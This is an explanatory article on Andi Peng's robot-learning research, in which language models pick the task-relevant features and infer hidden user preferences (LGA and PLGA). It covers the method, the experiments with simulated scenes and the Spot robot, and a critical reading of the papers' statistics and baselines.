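# Andi Peng's work on language-guided state abstractions for robot learning

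## Why do robots trained on demonstrations learn the wrong features?

Imitation learning teaches a robot by example. A person performs a task a few times, often by steering the robot remotely, and a learning algorithm fits a function that reproduces what the person did. Engineers do not have to program every movement, but examples take time and money to collect, and a robot trained on only a few often responds to some accidental property of the scene. Andi Peng, a computer scientist, worked on this problem as a doctoral student at MIT. In two 2024 papers, she and her co-authors used a language model (LM), a model trained on text, to pick out the properties of a scene that matter for a task.

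*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) starts with a recording of Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, picking up an orange and bringing it to a person. The recording alone doesn't show whether Spot should learn to grasp an object, fetch an orange or hand over a piece of fruit. If the table held an apple and a brush but no orange, Spot could take either object under the first interpretation, would have nothing to do under the second, and would take the apple under the third.

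### Behavioural cloning

A *state* $s$ is what the robot observes at one moment, here a camera image. An *action* $a$ is a command to its motors or gripper. A *policy* $\pi_\psi$ is a function from states to actions, usually a neural network, and $\psi$ stands for its adjustable weights. A *demonstration* is a recording of the task done correctly: a state, the action taken in it, the next state, and so on to the end. Behavioural cloning (BC) treats these recordings as ordinary training data and looks for the weights that make this quantity small:

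$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(s) - a \rVert_2^2\right]$$

$D$ is the collection of state and action pairs from all the demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Inside the brackets is the squared distance between the action the policy outputs and the action the person took. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) changes one thing. The policy also receives a goal $\ell$, in this case a sentence such as "bring me a fruit":

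$$\mathcal{L}_{GCBC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\ell)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(s,\ell) - a \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Both formulas score the match between actions. Neither has a term for the reason behind an action, and that is where the trouble starts.

Suppose a person records ten demonstrations of picking up a heart-shaped block. In all ten, the heart happens to be red and to stand beside a wooden bowl. At least three rules reproduce the person's actions perfectly. In a new scene, the heart is blue and lies at (10, 10) on the table, measured in centimetres. A red pan lies at (40, 10), and the bowl is now next to a letter block at (10, 50).

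| Rule the policy has learned | Loss on the ten demonstrations | Where it reaches in the new scene | Squared error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the heart | 0 | (10, 10), the heart | 0 |
| Go to the red object | 0 | (40, 10), the pan | 900 |
| Go to the object beside the bowl | 0 | (10, 50), the letter | 1,600 |

Redness and the bowl are spurious correlations because they accompany the right action in the training data but aren't the reason for it. All three rules have a loss of zero, so the training objective doesn't favour the right one. A neural network may also combine rules. One that averages the first two reaches for (25, 10), where there is nothing, even though it also has a loss of zero on the ten demonstrations.

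More data helps if it varies the right things. An eleventh demonstration with a blue heart rules out the colour rule, but not the bowl rule or rules based on any other coincidence in the room. People tend to record demonstrations in one place with the objects they have to hand, so there are many such coincidences. Adding the instruction does not help by itself. If all ten recordings carry the sentence "pick up the heart", then $\ell$ never varies and, as Peng and colleagues point out, GCBC reduces to plain BC. Some robot models in 2026 still learn the wrong features.

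The general name for a gap between the conditions of training and those of use is *covariate shift*, and the 2024 paper separates two kinds. One lies in the observations: the heart changes colour, or a new object appears on the table. The other lies in the instructions. A robot that has practised on "bring me a tomato" and "bring me an apple" hears "bring me a fruit", a sentence absent from its training, though every object in view is familiar. The remedies differ. A policy can survive a change of colour by ignoring colour, but no amount of ignoring will connect the word "fruit" to an apple. For that it needs some knowledge of what words mean. (Roboticists also use the term for a robot's own drift. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describe how a cloned policy that strays a little from the demonstrations reaches states the person never visited, where its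 errors compound.)

### State abstraction

If the policy never received the heart's colour or its neighbours, it could not learn the two bad rules. This is the idea behind a *state abstraction*, a simplified version of the observation that keeps only the features relevant to the task. A feature is any describable property, such as an object's type or colour. Two scenes that differ only in irrelevant features become the same abstract state, so what the policy learns in one also applies to the other.

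A state abstraction helps only if it keeps the right features. If it omits one the task needs, more demonstrations won't help, because that feature is missing from the policy's input. Keeping too many features lets the policy learn from coincidences again and increases the amount of data it needs. The hard part of the problem is therefore now an earlier step, in which a person or a system has to decide which features are relevant.

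People seem to make such decisions all the time. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a paper that *Nature* published in 2022, proposed that a person facing a task first forms a "construal", a selection of its cause-and-effect relations, and then plans as if nothing else existed. Someone who wants to move a coffee table may think about pulling the table and leave the couch out. If they then back into the couch, they left out too much. The paper gives each construal $c$ a value:

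$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified task, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan does in the real task, including the couch, and $C(c)$ is the mental effort, which the model sets equal to the number of relations in the construal.

To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. As the model predicted, people reported more awareness of the obstacles that a good construal would include. To check whether people were just noticing whatever lay near their path, the team ran another experiment with 78 people. They used mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it, and tested whether participants could recall where the obstacles had been. The analysis compared the construal model with ten other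 predictors, including standard search methods and low-level visual cues. Removing the construal model worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

The paper acknowledges that memory is an indirect measure of what someone was thinking while planning. It also doesn't explain how people find a good construal in the first place. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible selections, and scoring them all means making a plan for each, which is far more work than planning once with everything included. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people start simulating with very little, look where the simulation leads, and add an object only when it turns out to be in the way.

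The 2024 paper emphasizes that people already know from experience, common sense and direct instruction which features tend to matter for which tasks. It draws directly on the maze study, and Thomas Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, co-authored both. Still, the maze results are better read as motivation than as evidence that the method will work, because Ho's participants knew their goal and could see the whole maze, while a robot with ten recordings has to work out what the goal was.

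### Peng's route to the idea

Peng worked at MIT with the roboticists Julie Shah and Pulkit Agrawal, who advised her master's thesis. In May 2024 she joined the AI company Anthropic, where, according to MATS's profile *Andi Peng*, she led safety evaluations on national security. She later co-founded humans&, a start-up that raised its first $480 million in January 2026, three months after its founding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026). She told *The New York Times* that she left Anthropic because its drive for models that work alone for hours had never motivated her: "I think of machines and humans as complementary." Landymore, in *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*, relays the remark with open scepticism about the company. The remark does fit her earlier research on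 robots, which relied heavily on people.

Her 2022 paper with Andreea Bobu, then at the University of California, Berkeley, is a proposal without experiments. In it, they criticize both of the usual ways to give a robot a representation, its internal account of what matters in a task. Engineers can write the features by hand, but they cannot think of everything that every future user will care about. A deep network can instead extract features from raw images, but this takes a great deal of data and ties the result to the tasks in that data. Bobu and Peng trace the difficulty to demonstrations themselves, which people give to teach how to do a task and which reveal only indirectly what matters for doing it. They propose that a person first teach the robot the relevant features and then the task.

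A person can teach a robot a feature by labelling many states with a number, such as how upright a cup is, but this is tedious and people are imprecise at it. Bobu and Peng prefer what earlier work called a feature trace, in which the person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. The person still has to do this once for each feature. Bobu and Peng also describe a problem they call feature confusion, in which the person's input refers to something missing from the robot's representation, yet the representation can explain the input anyway. For example, a robot that represents colour but not shape could explain the ten red hearts by colour alone.

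In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) call this problem *representation misalignment*, meaning that the robot's learned representation does not capture the human's. A robot carrying coffee might focus on moving efficiently while its owner cares about the angle of the mug. Peng's master's thesis, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (2023), formulates the problem mathematically and examines whether ordinary users can help repair it.

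The repair method appeared separately in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023). In its running example, a household robot has seen ceramic and metal mugs in the factory and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner confirms that the attempt failed and demonstrates the right behaviour once. The system then searches for the smallest edit to the scene that would have made the old policy act as the owner did, to within a small tolerance at every step. Here the edit turns the glass mug into a ceramic one. The owner sees this imagined success next to the real failure and says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the system copies the demonstration with the mug in every material on its list and retrains the policy on the copies. This removes the coincidence between "mug" and "ceramic" from the data.

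If the owner thinks of the glass object as a cup, the answer is yes, and the robot would learn the wrong lesson from copying. Peng and colleagues ask the user because what counts as irrelevant depends on what that person wants.

In a pilot, none of the five participants could pick out the relevant features better than chance from the robot's behaviour alone. In the main study, twenty people each judged twelve failures across three simulated environments, and they identified the true cause significantly more often after seeing the imagined success. The improvement was largest in VIMA, a simulated table-top with 29 object shapes and 81 colours. When the changed feature mattered to the assigned goal, participants recognised this 79% of the time. The study's design somewhat favours the method. Everyone answered first without the imagined success and then with it, so part of the improvement may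 come from a second look. A program, not the participants, provided the corrective demonstrations. The search used brute force and relied on a ready-made list of features and an editor that could change any of them.

These methods also need human labour for each kind of failure. Somebody has to watch the robot go wrong, perform the task once and judge a feature, and the 2022 proposal would have people teach the features too. Yet much of what people provide is common knowledge. Almost everyone would agree that a mug's colour doesn't affect how to pick it up, and that an apple is a fruit but a brush isn't. An LM has learned much of this from text, and can apply it before the robot has failed at anything. Language-guided abstraction, the method of the first 2024 paper, uses an LM to choose the features from the instruction before the policy is trained. But general knowledge isn't enough to determine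 whether a particular owner regards the glass object as a mug.

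## How does language-guided abstraction work, and how well did it do?

Language-guided abstraction (LGA) places a filter between the camera and the policy. The filter blanks out everything in the image except what the LM has judged relevant to the instruction. Peng and colleagues write the filter as a function $\hat f$, which takes a state $s$ and an instruction $\ell$ and returns an abstract state $\hat s$. It has three steps:

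1. *Textualization* turns the image into a list of features in words. For a table in front of Spot, the list might contain "water", "orange" and "drill", each with its position in the image.
2. *Feature abstraction* gives the list and the instruction to the LM, which keeps only the relevant entries. For "bring me the fruit", it keeps the orange.
3. *Instantiation* turns the remaining entries back into an image. In the simulated experiments this is a *goal mask*, in which the pixels of relevant objects are one and all others are zero.

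The policy then learns by behavioural cloning, with the filtered image in place of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LGA} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\ell)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_{\hat\psi}(\hat f(s,\ell)) - a \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The only change from the GCBC formula is that $\ell$ goes to the filter instead of the policy.

In the earlier example, all ten demonstrations show a red heart beside a wooden bowl. For "pick up the heart", every mask contains only a white heart on a black background, so the heart's red color and the bowl are gone. In the new scene, the blue heart at (10, 10) produces the same white shape, and the mask leaves out the red pan.

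Not giving the policy the instruction also helps it handle new sentences. A GCBC policy has to learn what each sentence means from the demonstrations, and a few demonstrations teach it very little about language. In LGA, a new sentence can only change which objects appear in the mask. If the policy has learned to fetch an apple on "bring me an apple", and the LM picks out the apple for "bring me a fruit", the mask looks the same as in training and the policy needs no new skill. The demonstrations still have to teach the movement itself, such as turning an object by 125 degrees, which is hard to describe in words. LGA uses an LM to help the robot learn a new skill, whereas many earlier systems used one to choose among skills the robot already had.

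One weakness of the mask is that it gives every relevant object the same value. For "sweep the block without touching the pan", both the block and the pan are white, so the policy has to tell the target from the obstacle by their outlines. Peng and colleagues suggest future versions could use graded maps to highlight areas to avoid.

One sentence in the paper's appendix describes LGA as a network with two inputs, the mask and the original image. That contradicts the loss above and instead fits LGA-S, a variant the team built for comparison. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier workshop version, where it also appears. In that version, Peng and colleagues did give LGA both inputs in case the mask lacked something important.

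### One instruction, 110 questions

In the simulated experiments GPT-4 never received a scene. For each instruction, the team asked it about every object type and every colour or texture in the simulator, one at a time. With 29 types and 81 colours, that makes 110 questions. (The list of colours in the appendix actually has 83 entries.)

Given the command "Bring me a consonant with a warm color on it," GPT-4 judges each object type and each colour separately. A fixed opening message explains that a robot arm is learning to manipulate objects, lists all the types and colours, and states that any type can come in any colour. Each question then repeats the command, names one type or colour, such as "letter T", and asks whether the target could have that property in a scene with only some of the types and colours. GPT-4 reasons step by step and finishes with "yes" or "no". It answered yes for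 the letters G, M, R, T and V, no for the other 24 types, and yes for 22 colours, including red, dark orange and yellow swirl. An object appears in the mask if GPT-4 answered yes for both its type and its colour.

Two separate lists can't express every instruction. For "a red apple or a green pear", one list contains apple and pear and the other contains red and green, so green apples and red pears are also accepted. Another instruction calls for a letter, or the alphabetically earliest one if there are several, so the right choice depends on what else is on the table. GPT-4 accepted every available letter except V. If the table holds an A and an E, both appear in the mask, and the policy would have to learn alphabetical order from their shapes.

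Peng, Sucholutsky and Li, the paper's first three authors, wrote an answer key that defines the correct features for each instruction. The appendix also contains GPT-4's answers, so the two can be compared:

| Instruction | GPT-4's object types | GPT-4's colours and textures |
|---|---|---|
| The red heart | Match the key | All 4 in the key, plus red swirl |
| A consonant with a warm colour | Match the key | 16 of the 37 in the key, plus 6 others |
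| A vowel with multiple colours | Match the key | 56 of the 62 in the key, plus plain yellow, dark yellow and dark green |
| Something to drink water out of | Bowl and container, but not pan | Match the key |

Some of these differences look like problems with the key. It counts dark red swirl as red but not red swirl, leaves plain red out of its warm colours, and accepts a pan for drinking water, though few people drink from one. Others are clearly GPT-4's mistakes. It counted plain yellow as multiple colours, and for the warm consonant it accepted dark red and green stripes but not red and green stripes. GPT-4 answered each question separately, so nothing kept its answers consistent. It was also given only names, and the word "plastic" doesn't indicate that the key treats this texture as multicoloured.

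The warm-colour instruction could have caused serious trouble, because the team drew its test scenes from the key. If those scenes used the key's colours equally often and the filter used GPT-4's lists, the mask would omit the target in more than half of them. The paper reports only an average over all the instructions for this experiment, so readers can't tell how the policy did on this one.

### Thirteen scenarios in simulation

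The scenes come from the table-top simulator introduced in *VIMA* (2022). It provides a picture from above along with the exact outline and description of every object, so LGA's first step involved no computer vision. A scripted program with access to the objects' positions, rather than a person, performs the demonstrations. Perfect outlines may not have been a large advantage in this setting, because *VIMA* reports that its own policy did almost as well with an object detector as with perfect object locations. But that detector had extra training for the simulator, and a real kitchen contains far more than 29 types of object.

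Peng and colleagues used three kinds of task. In pick-and-place, the arm puts an object on a pallet. In rotation, it turns an object by a set angle, and in sweeping, it pushes an object while avoiding another. The policy chooses a position and a rotation, and it succeeds if it performs the right action on the target to within a small distance. A typical pick-and-place scene has one target and one random distractor, so a policy that picked an object at random would choose the target half the time.

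The team compared seven methods:

| Method | Who chooses the features | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| LGA | GPT-4 | Mask |
| LGA-HILL ("human in the loop") | GPT-4, then a person edits the lists | Mask |
| Human | A person, from scratch | Mask |
| GCBC-DART | Nobody | Image and instruction; training adds five noisy copies of each demonstration |
| GCBC-SEG | Nobody | Image and the outlines of objects |
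| LGA-S | GPT-4 | Mask and original image |
| LGA-L | GPT-4 | The chosen features as text, without a mask |

The main experiment covered thirteen scenarios: nine pick-and-place, two rotation and two sweeping. The team trained a separate policy for each scenario on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested it on 20 scenes. On average, LGA, LGA-HILL and Human succeeded more often than the two GCBC methods at every number of demonstrations. LGA did about as well as LGA-HILL, so human editing made little difference to the policies.

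Twenty scenes per scenario is a small sample. If the true success rate is 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 20} \approx 9$ percentage points. The average over all thirteen scenarios uses 260 scenes, so its standard error is only about 2.5 points, not counting differences between training runs. This makes the overall ranking more reliable than a comparison on a single task.

This experiment doesn't show how much of LGA's improvement comes from the mask, because a good list of features also improves the training scenes. The program drew each target's type and colour at random from the selected lists, so for "bring me the heart" it generated hearts in every colour. A person at home with one red heart would not have such varied data.

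### The time people saved

Eighteen people from the MIT community chose features for nine pick-and-place instructions, once from scratch and once by editing GPT-4's answers. Half of them did the editing first. They took significantly less time when editing than when starting from scratch (p < 0.001). The workshop version reports the same result for 14 people who had no degree in science or engineering and had never worked with machine learning.

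Much of this saving may come from less typing and pasting, since participants who started from scratch had to enter every chosen feature into a file. For "bring me the heart", that meant all 83 colours, even though colour obviously doesn't matter. A button for "any colour" would have saved a lot of time too. The study shows that GPT-4 is quicker than filling in this file by hand, which is a weaker result than showing that people find it hard to decide which features matter.

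### New colours, extra objects and new instructions

Peng and colleagues tested the red-heart problem more directly by limiting the training colours in four of the scenarios, for example to red and blue. After 50 demonstrations, they tested each policy on 20 scenes with either a new colour, such as pink, or an additional distractor. LGA and LGA-S were more robust than GCBC-DART.

LGA's result with new colours follows almost directly from its design. GPT-4 accepts any colour for "heart" and the simulator outlines the heart perfectly, so a pink heart produces the same mask as a red one. The LGA-S result is more informative because that policy also received the original image and could have learned to rely on colour, yet it still did better than GCBC-DART.

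But GCBC-DART is a weak baseline for this test. Adding noise to demonstrations can prepare a policy for small errors in the robot's movements, but it doesn't add any pink hearts to the training data. Randomly recolouring the objects in the training images would have made a fairer comparison. The team also left GCBC-SEG out of this experiment.

LGA-L did worse than the versions with masks. Peng and colleagues conclude that a policy needs the features tied to the scene, not just named. This is surely true, but the comparison is lopsided because LGA-L, as the paper describes it, receives only the text of the chosen features. If the task is to pick up a heart, the policy has no image of the table from which to locate it.

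The last simulated experiment tested unfamiliar instructions. Each training scene contained one of two objects, such as a tomato or an apple, and came with a matching instruction. Test scenes contained both objects and came with either a familiar instruction, such as "Bring me an apple", or a new one, "Bring me a fruit". Similar tasks involved things to put food in and utensils to avoid. LGA and LGA-S again did better than GCBC-DART.

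A GCBC policy can easily learn the wrong rule from the training scenes. Because only one candidate object is on the table, the policy can reach zero loss by ignoring the instruction and picking up whatever is there. That rule doesn't determine which object to pick up when both are present. LGA avoids this problem as long as the LM selects only one of them.

"Bring me a fruit" is an odd choice of test, though, because a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. If GPT-4 accepts both, the mask contains two objects, a situation the policy never encountered in training. The paper doesn't specify which object counted as correct, and neither an apple nor a tomato is on its list of 29 object types. The workshop version used a better example. Peng and colleagues trained policies to fetch a bowl or a star, then asked for something from a typical kitchen, which fits only the bowl.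 LGA did better than GCBC in that test too. The later paper's success rates appear to average over familiar and new instructions, so readers can't tell how often LGA succeeded on the new ones.

### Trials with Spot

The trials with Spot tested the whole process on real camera images. A person steered the robot once through each of two tasks, bringing a piece of fruit to someone and dropping a drink into a recycling bin. The Segment Anything model outlined the objects in the front camera's image, and the Detic model described them in words. An LM then chose the relevant objects. For the tests, the team changed the scene, for instance by replacing a soda can with a water bottle and adding distractors.

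Peng and colleagues report that Spot completed both tasks "consistently", but they don't give the number of attempts or compare LGA with any other method. They also don't say how far the target moved between the demonstration and the tests, which matters because one demonstration can't teach a neural network how the grasp should change with the object's position. The policy produced the entire sequence of actions from the first image, so it couldn't respond to anything that changed afterward.

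Peng said in MIT News' *Natural language boosts LLM performance in coding, planning, and robotics* (2024) that by turning what a robot sees into text, language models "can essentially build important world knowledge for a robot". But most of the failures with Spot occurred when the system found an object and could not describe it well. A language model can't identify an orange as a fruit, for example, if the description never calls it an orange. The simulated experiments could not reveal this weakness because the simulator supplied the correct descriptions.

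## What if the instruction leaves out something the person cares about?

A person teaches Spot to throw away a can. In one demonstration, they steer the robot straight across a shirt on the floor to reach the bin. In another, they steer it around a drill because they want the robot to keep clear of electronics, but they never say so. Given only the instruction "throw away the can", LGA keeps the can and the bin and masks out both the shirt and the drill.

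The policy then receives the same image in both cases, paired with two different paths. Behavioural cloning penalises squared error, so the policy learns to average the contradictory examples. If half the demonstrations go straight and the other half swing one metre to the left, the policy learns to swing half a metre to the left every time, whether or not there is a drill.

In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) call the missing information a hidden preference, written $\theta$. Their method, PLGA, is based on the idea that if someone behaves differently in two scenes with the same mask, something outside the mask probably matters to them.

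### From two demonstrations to a preference

PLGA has four steps:

1. *Find a pair.* The program draws pairs of demonstrations at random and looks for two whose paths are more than 0.2 apart even though LGA gives their starting scenes the same abstraction.
2. *List possible preferences.* GPT-4 receives the features the two scenes share, the features that differ, and the information that the user took a different path. It returns a short list of preferences that could explain the change, with probabilities that add up to 1.
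3. *Choose or ask.* If the probabilities clearly favour one preference, the program adopts it. Otherwise the robot asks the person.
4. *Select the features.* GPT-4 picks the relevant features again, this time with the preference taken into account.

The new abstraction function is

$$\hat f^{\,PLGA}(s,\ell,\hat\theta) = C^{-1}\big(LM_{abs}(C(s),\ell,\hat\theta)\big)$$

Here $C$, $LM_{abs}$ and $C^{-1}$ are LGA's steps of describing the scene, selecting features and drawing the mask. The only addition is $\hat\theta$, the estimated preference. When $\hat\theta$ is "avoid electronics", the mask includes the drill but not the shirt, so the policy can learn when to go around an object.

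GPT-4 gets no description of how the behaviour changed. Peng and colleagues considered providing one, but software is poor at putting movements into words, and narrating every demonstration would burden the person. Comparing the scenes still narrows the search a great deal. In a room with ten objects, a person could care about any of 1,024 combinations, but if the main difference between two recordings is that a drill has replaced a shirt, few remain plausible.

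The first step is more fragile than it looks. In the simulator, objects stand in one of three positions, so two scenes can easily produce identical masks. Two photographs from a real camera almost never will, and the algorithm has no tolerance for small differences. People also vary their movements for no particular reason, yet the prompt presents every such change as the result of a preference. (The threshold itself is ambiguous, since the paper's pseudocode squares the distance and its text does not.)

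The prompts in the appendix don't quite match the formulas either. The prompt for guessing preferences has no place for the instruction, and the prompt for selecting features has no place for the preference, though the team may have added it to the instruction. The feature-selection prompt also covers only whether the "target object" could have a given property, which seems ill-suited to determining whether a stove is an obstacle.

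### When should the robot ask?

PLGA measures GPT-4's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. If $H$ is below 1.0, the robot goes ahead with the most likely preference; otherwise, it asks. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so the table gives entropy in both nats (natural logarithm) and bits (base 2). The probabilities are invented for illustration.

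| Probabilities of the candidates | Entropy in nats | Entropy in bits | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.75 | Proceeds |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.97 | Proceeds |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | Proceeds if the unit is nats, asks if it is bits |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 | Asks |

The second row shows a drawback of adopting a single preference. Suppose the candidates are "avoid electronics" at 0.60 and "avoid anything valuable" at 0.40. The robot adopts the first, so the mask omits a vase on the floor despite a 40% chance that the person cares about it. A more cautious program would keep every object that matters under any likely preference.

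Entropy also depends on how GPT-4 words its list. "Avoid electronics" and "stay away from electrical devices" count as two candidates even though they would produce the same mask, so asking the person to choose between them would be pointless. The rule also doesn't account for the disruption a question causes. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), the robot asks only when the expected information gain outweighs the disruption.

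A deeper problem is that the probabilities are just confidence scores that GPT-4 writes down when asked. Newer models are still unreliable at this. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models, and several did worse than a baseline of random guessing with suitably low confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are systematically overconfident. Both works concern confidence in answers to questions, not guesses about a person's wishes, but if the same bias applies here, entropy will be too low and the robot will ask too rarely.

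### Nine preferences in simulation

Peng and colleagues first tested PLGA without any questions to the user, in a version of the VIMA simulator with up to 48 object types and 17 colours and textures. They paired nine tasks with preferences that most people would be expected to share:

| Instruction | Hidden preference |
|---|---|
| Bring me a tomato | A ripe one |
| Bring me something to put food in | A container |
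| Bring me a cereal bowl | A dry one |
| Put down my mug | Not on electronics |
| Put down the pan | On a stable surface |
| Put away my food | In a suitable place for it |
| Sweep the food into the sink | Avoid hot objects |
| Sweep the dust into the container | Sweep only over suitable surfaces |
| Sweep the food into the sink | Avoid sharp objects |

The second preference is hardly hidden, since the instruction is already a request for something to put food in. Other preferences depend on a color code in the answer key, where ripe tomatoes and hot stoves are the ones that are red or dark red.

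For each task, a scripted program produced 20 demonstrations, ten with the relevant feature in the scene and ten without. For example, it swept food around a hot stove but straight across a cold one. The team added one unrelated object, such as a flower, as a distraction. The guessing is fairly easy because the two scenes differ in only a few ways, whereas two recordings made in a real kitchen on different days could differ in dozens.

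PLGA tended to do better than LGA and GCBC, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the nine tasks. But the team tested the policies on only five scenes per task, so every success rate is a multiple of 20%. A policy that succeeds half the time has a 19% chance of scoring 80% or more on five scenes. If PLGA made no difference, nine tests at the 5% level would still produce about 0.45 false positives on average, so luck could explain one of the four significant results but is very unlikely to explain all of them. Peng and colleagues write that the trend "softly supports" their hypothesis and that more trials may be necessary.

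The advantage over LGA comes partly from the design of the tasks. When the hidden preference concerns an obstacle, LGA leaves that obstacle out, and its policy learns from the contradictory examples described above. The experiment could have shown how well GPT-4 guesses preferences, but the team reports only the success of the final policies. A policy might have failed because of a wrong guess, a wrong choice of features or poor training.

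In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) separately measure how well a model guesses the unstated preference. The model sees three demonstrations in a simulated household, then has to name the preference that applies to a new, incomplete instruction. In the paper's current version, which includes models from 2026, GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time when given exact logs of the demonstrated actions. Without any demonstrations, it was right 50% of the time, using only general knowledge.

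That average combines two kinds of preference with very different results. For preferences about where things go or how to handle them, GPT-5.5 scored 92% with demonstrations and 82% without. For preferences about the order of tasks, it scored 78% with demonstrations and 19% without. General knowledge helps a lot in deciding whether eggs belong in the fridge, but it can't determine whether someone likes to tidy up before eating. PLGA's nine preferences are mostly of the first kind, for which a language model needs little evidence from the person.

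Perception is still a weak point. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to work from video instead of logs, named only 58% of the preferences correctly. The simulated experiments for LGA and PLGA avoided this difficulty.

### What happened when people stated their preferences

General knowledge can't reveal someone's favourite food. For the second experiment, Peng and colleagues created three tasks with more personal preferences: a favourite food to pick up, a preferred dish to put food on, and a type of object to avoid. They first confirmed that GPT-4's answers had higher entropy for these tasks than for the nine earlier ones (t(10) = −3.49, p = 0.005). They based the threshold of 1.0 on this comparison, so it fits these twelve tasks, but the experiment doesn't test it on new ones.

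Twelve people aged 18 to 29 read six short scenarios, such as having guests over for dinner or needing to store food, and told the robot what mattered in two ways. With PLGA, they described their preference in a sentence. With an interactive version of LGA, they received GPT-4's list of relevant features and corrected it by typing. Afterwards they rated both methods on seven-point scales based on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

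| Rating | PLGA compared with editing the list | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Lower | t(11) = −2.46, p < 0.05 |
| Physical demand | Lower | t(11) = −2.54, p < 0.05 |
| Feeling rushed | Lower | t(11) = −7.40, p < 0.001 |
| Frustration | Lower | t(11) = −8.48, p < 0.001 |
| Effort | Lower | t(11) = −8.99, p < 0.001 |
| Perceived performance | No significant difference | t(11) = 1.60, p = 0.14 |

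Peng and colleagues call the workload result "not surprising", which is fair because writing a sentence is easier than checking a long list of objects and colours. They also conclude that the easier method didn't reduce performance quality. A study of twelve people is too small to establish that, because it can easily miss a moderate difference. The performance rating also measures people's impressions rather than what the robot did.

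The team then trained policies on the stated preferences, and these did better than policies from GCBC, LGA without human editing, and PLGA when GPT-4 guessed the preferences. The improvement over LGA, the strongest of the three, was significant (p < 0.05). Guessing a personal preference was apparently no better than ignoring it, which is a good reason to ask people what they prefer.

Peng and colleagues judged correctness in these tests against the feature lists that participants had edited by hand. This standard is reasonable but imperfect. Participants found this method frustrating, so some lists may contain oversights. The lists also started as GPT-4's suggestions, and anyone who left a suggestion unchanged moved the standard closer to plain LGA. That would have put PLGA at a disadvantage, which makes its lead a little more convincing.

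Still, only one of the four methods compared had the person's answer. The comparison shows that GPT-4 can turn a sentence about someone's wishes into a useful set of features, but it doesn't test whether the robot can detect when to ask, because the researchers asked every participant for a preference regardless of the entropy.

### The drill and the laptop

For the trials on Spot, a person steered the robot through demonstrations of two tasks, and GPT-4 guessed the preferences without asking. One preference was to put cans in the recycling bin if there was one and in the rubbish otherwise. The team demonstrated this with a soda can and tested it with a water bottle. The other was to avoid electronics. In the demonstrations, Spot walked straight across a shirt but went around a drill. In the tests it found a laptop or a pair of trousers in its way. (The paper's two descriptions of the tasks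 disagree about which preference went with which instruction.)

Spot avoided the laptop, although no demonstration had included one. The language model did most of the generalising. Once GPT-4 had produced a preference that covered both drills and laptops, the mask showed the laptop as a white obstacle, as it had shown the drill, and the policy only had to go around it.

However, the test doesn't show that GPT-4 found the right preference. Someone who avoids hard objects, or expensive ones, would also walk around a drill and a laptop but step on trousers. A ceramic bowl on the floor would have helped to distinguish these preferences. As with LGA, Peng and colleagues report consistent success without giving the number of attempts or comparing the method with another, and most failures came from poor descriptions of objects.

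### What PLGA ignores

PLGA doesn't use information about how the person's behaviour changed, which Peng and colleagues list as a limitation. GPT-4 receives the same prompt whether the person swerved away from the drill or went over to pick it up. In the second case, the preference might be "put tools away", so a laptop would be irrelevant. PLGA also doesn't capture how far the person prefers to stay from an obstacle.

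*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the person's movements to decide when the robot should ask, whereas PLGA, which Bobu also co-authored, relies on a language model's stated confidence. For example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The cup stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from the laptop varies widely. Either the person doesn't care about the distance or they were too busy with the cup to control it. The robot can't tell which, so it names the feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered people's preferences better than random ones. The method needs a list of measurable features to begin with.

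PLGA also has no way to revise a preference over repeated interactions. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) describe a system that stores preferences as short written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." When its choices get unexpectedly worse, the system can ask the person another question and rewrite a rule, but it keeps the new version only if accuracy on earlier decisions doesn't fall. In tests on ambiguous kitchen tasks, it chose the preferred action 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a language model with no information about the user. But Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that people's preferences stay the same, and their system picks from a list of actions instead of training a robot to move.

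### Whose preferences does the language model guess?

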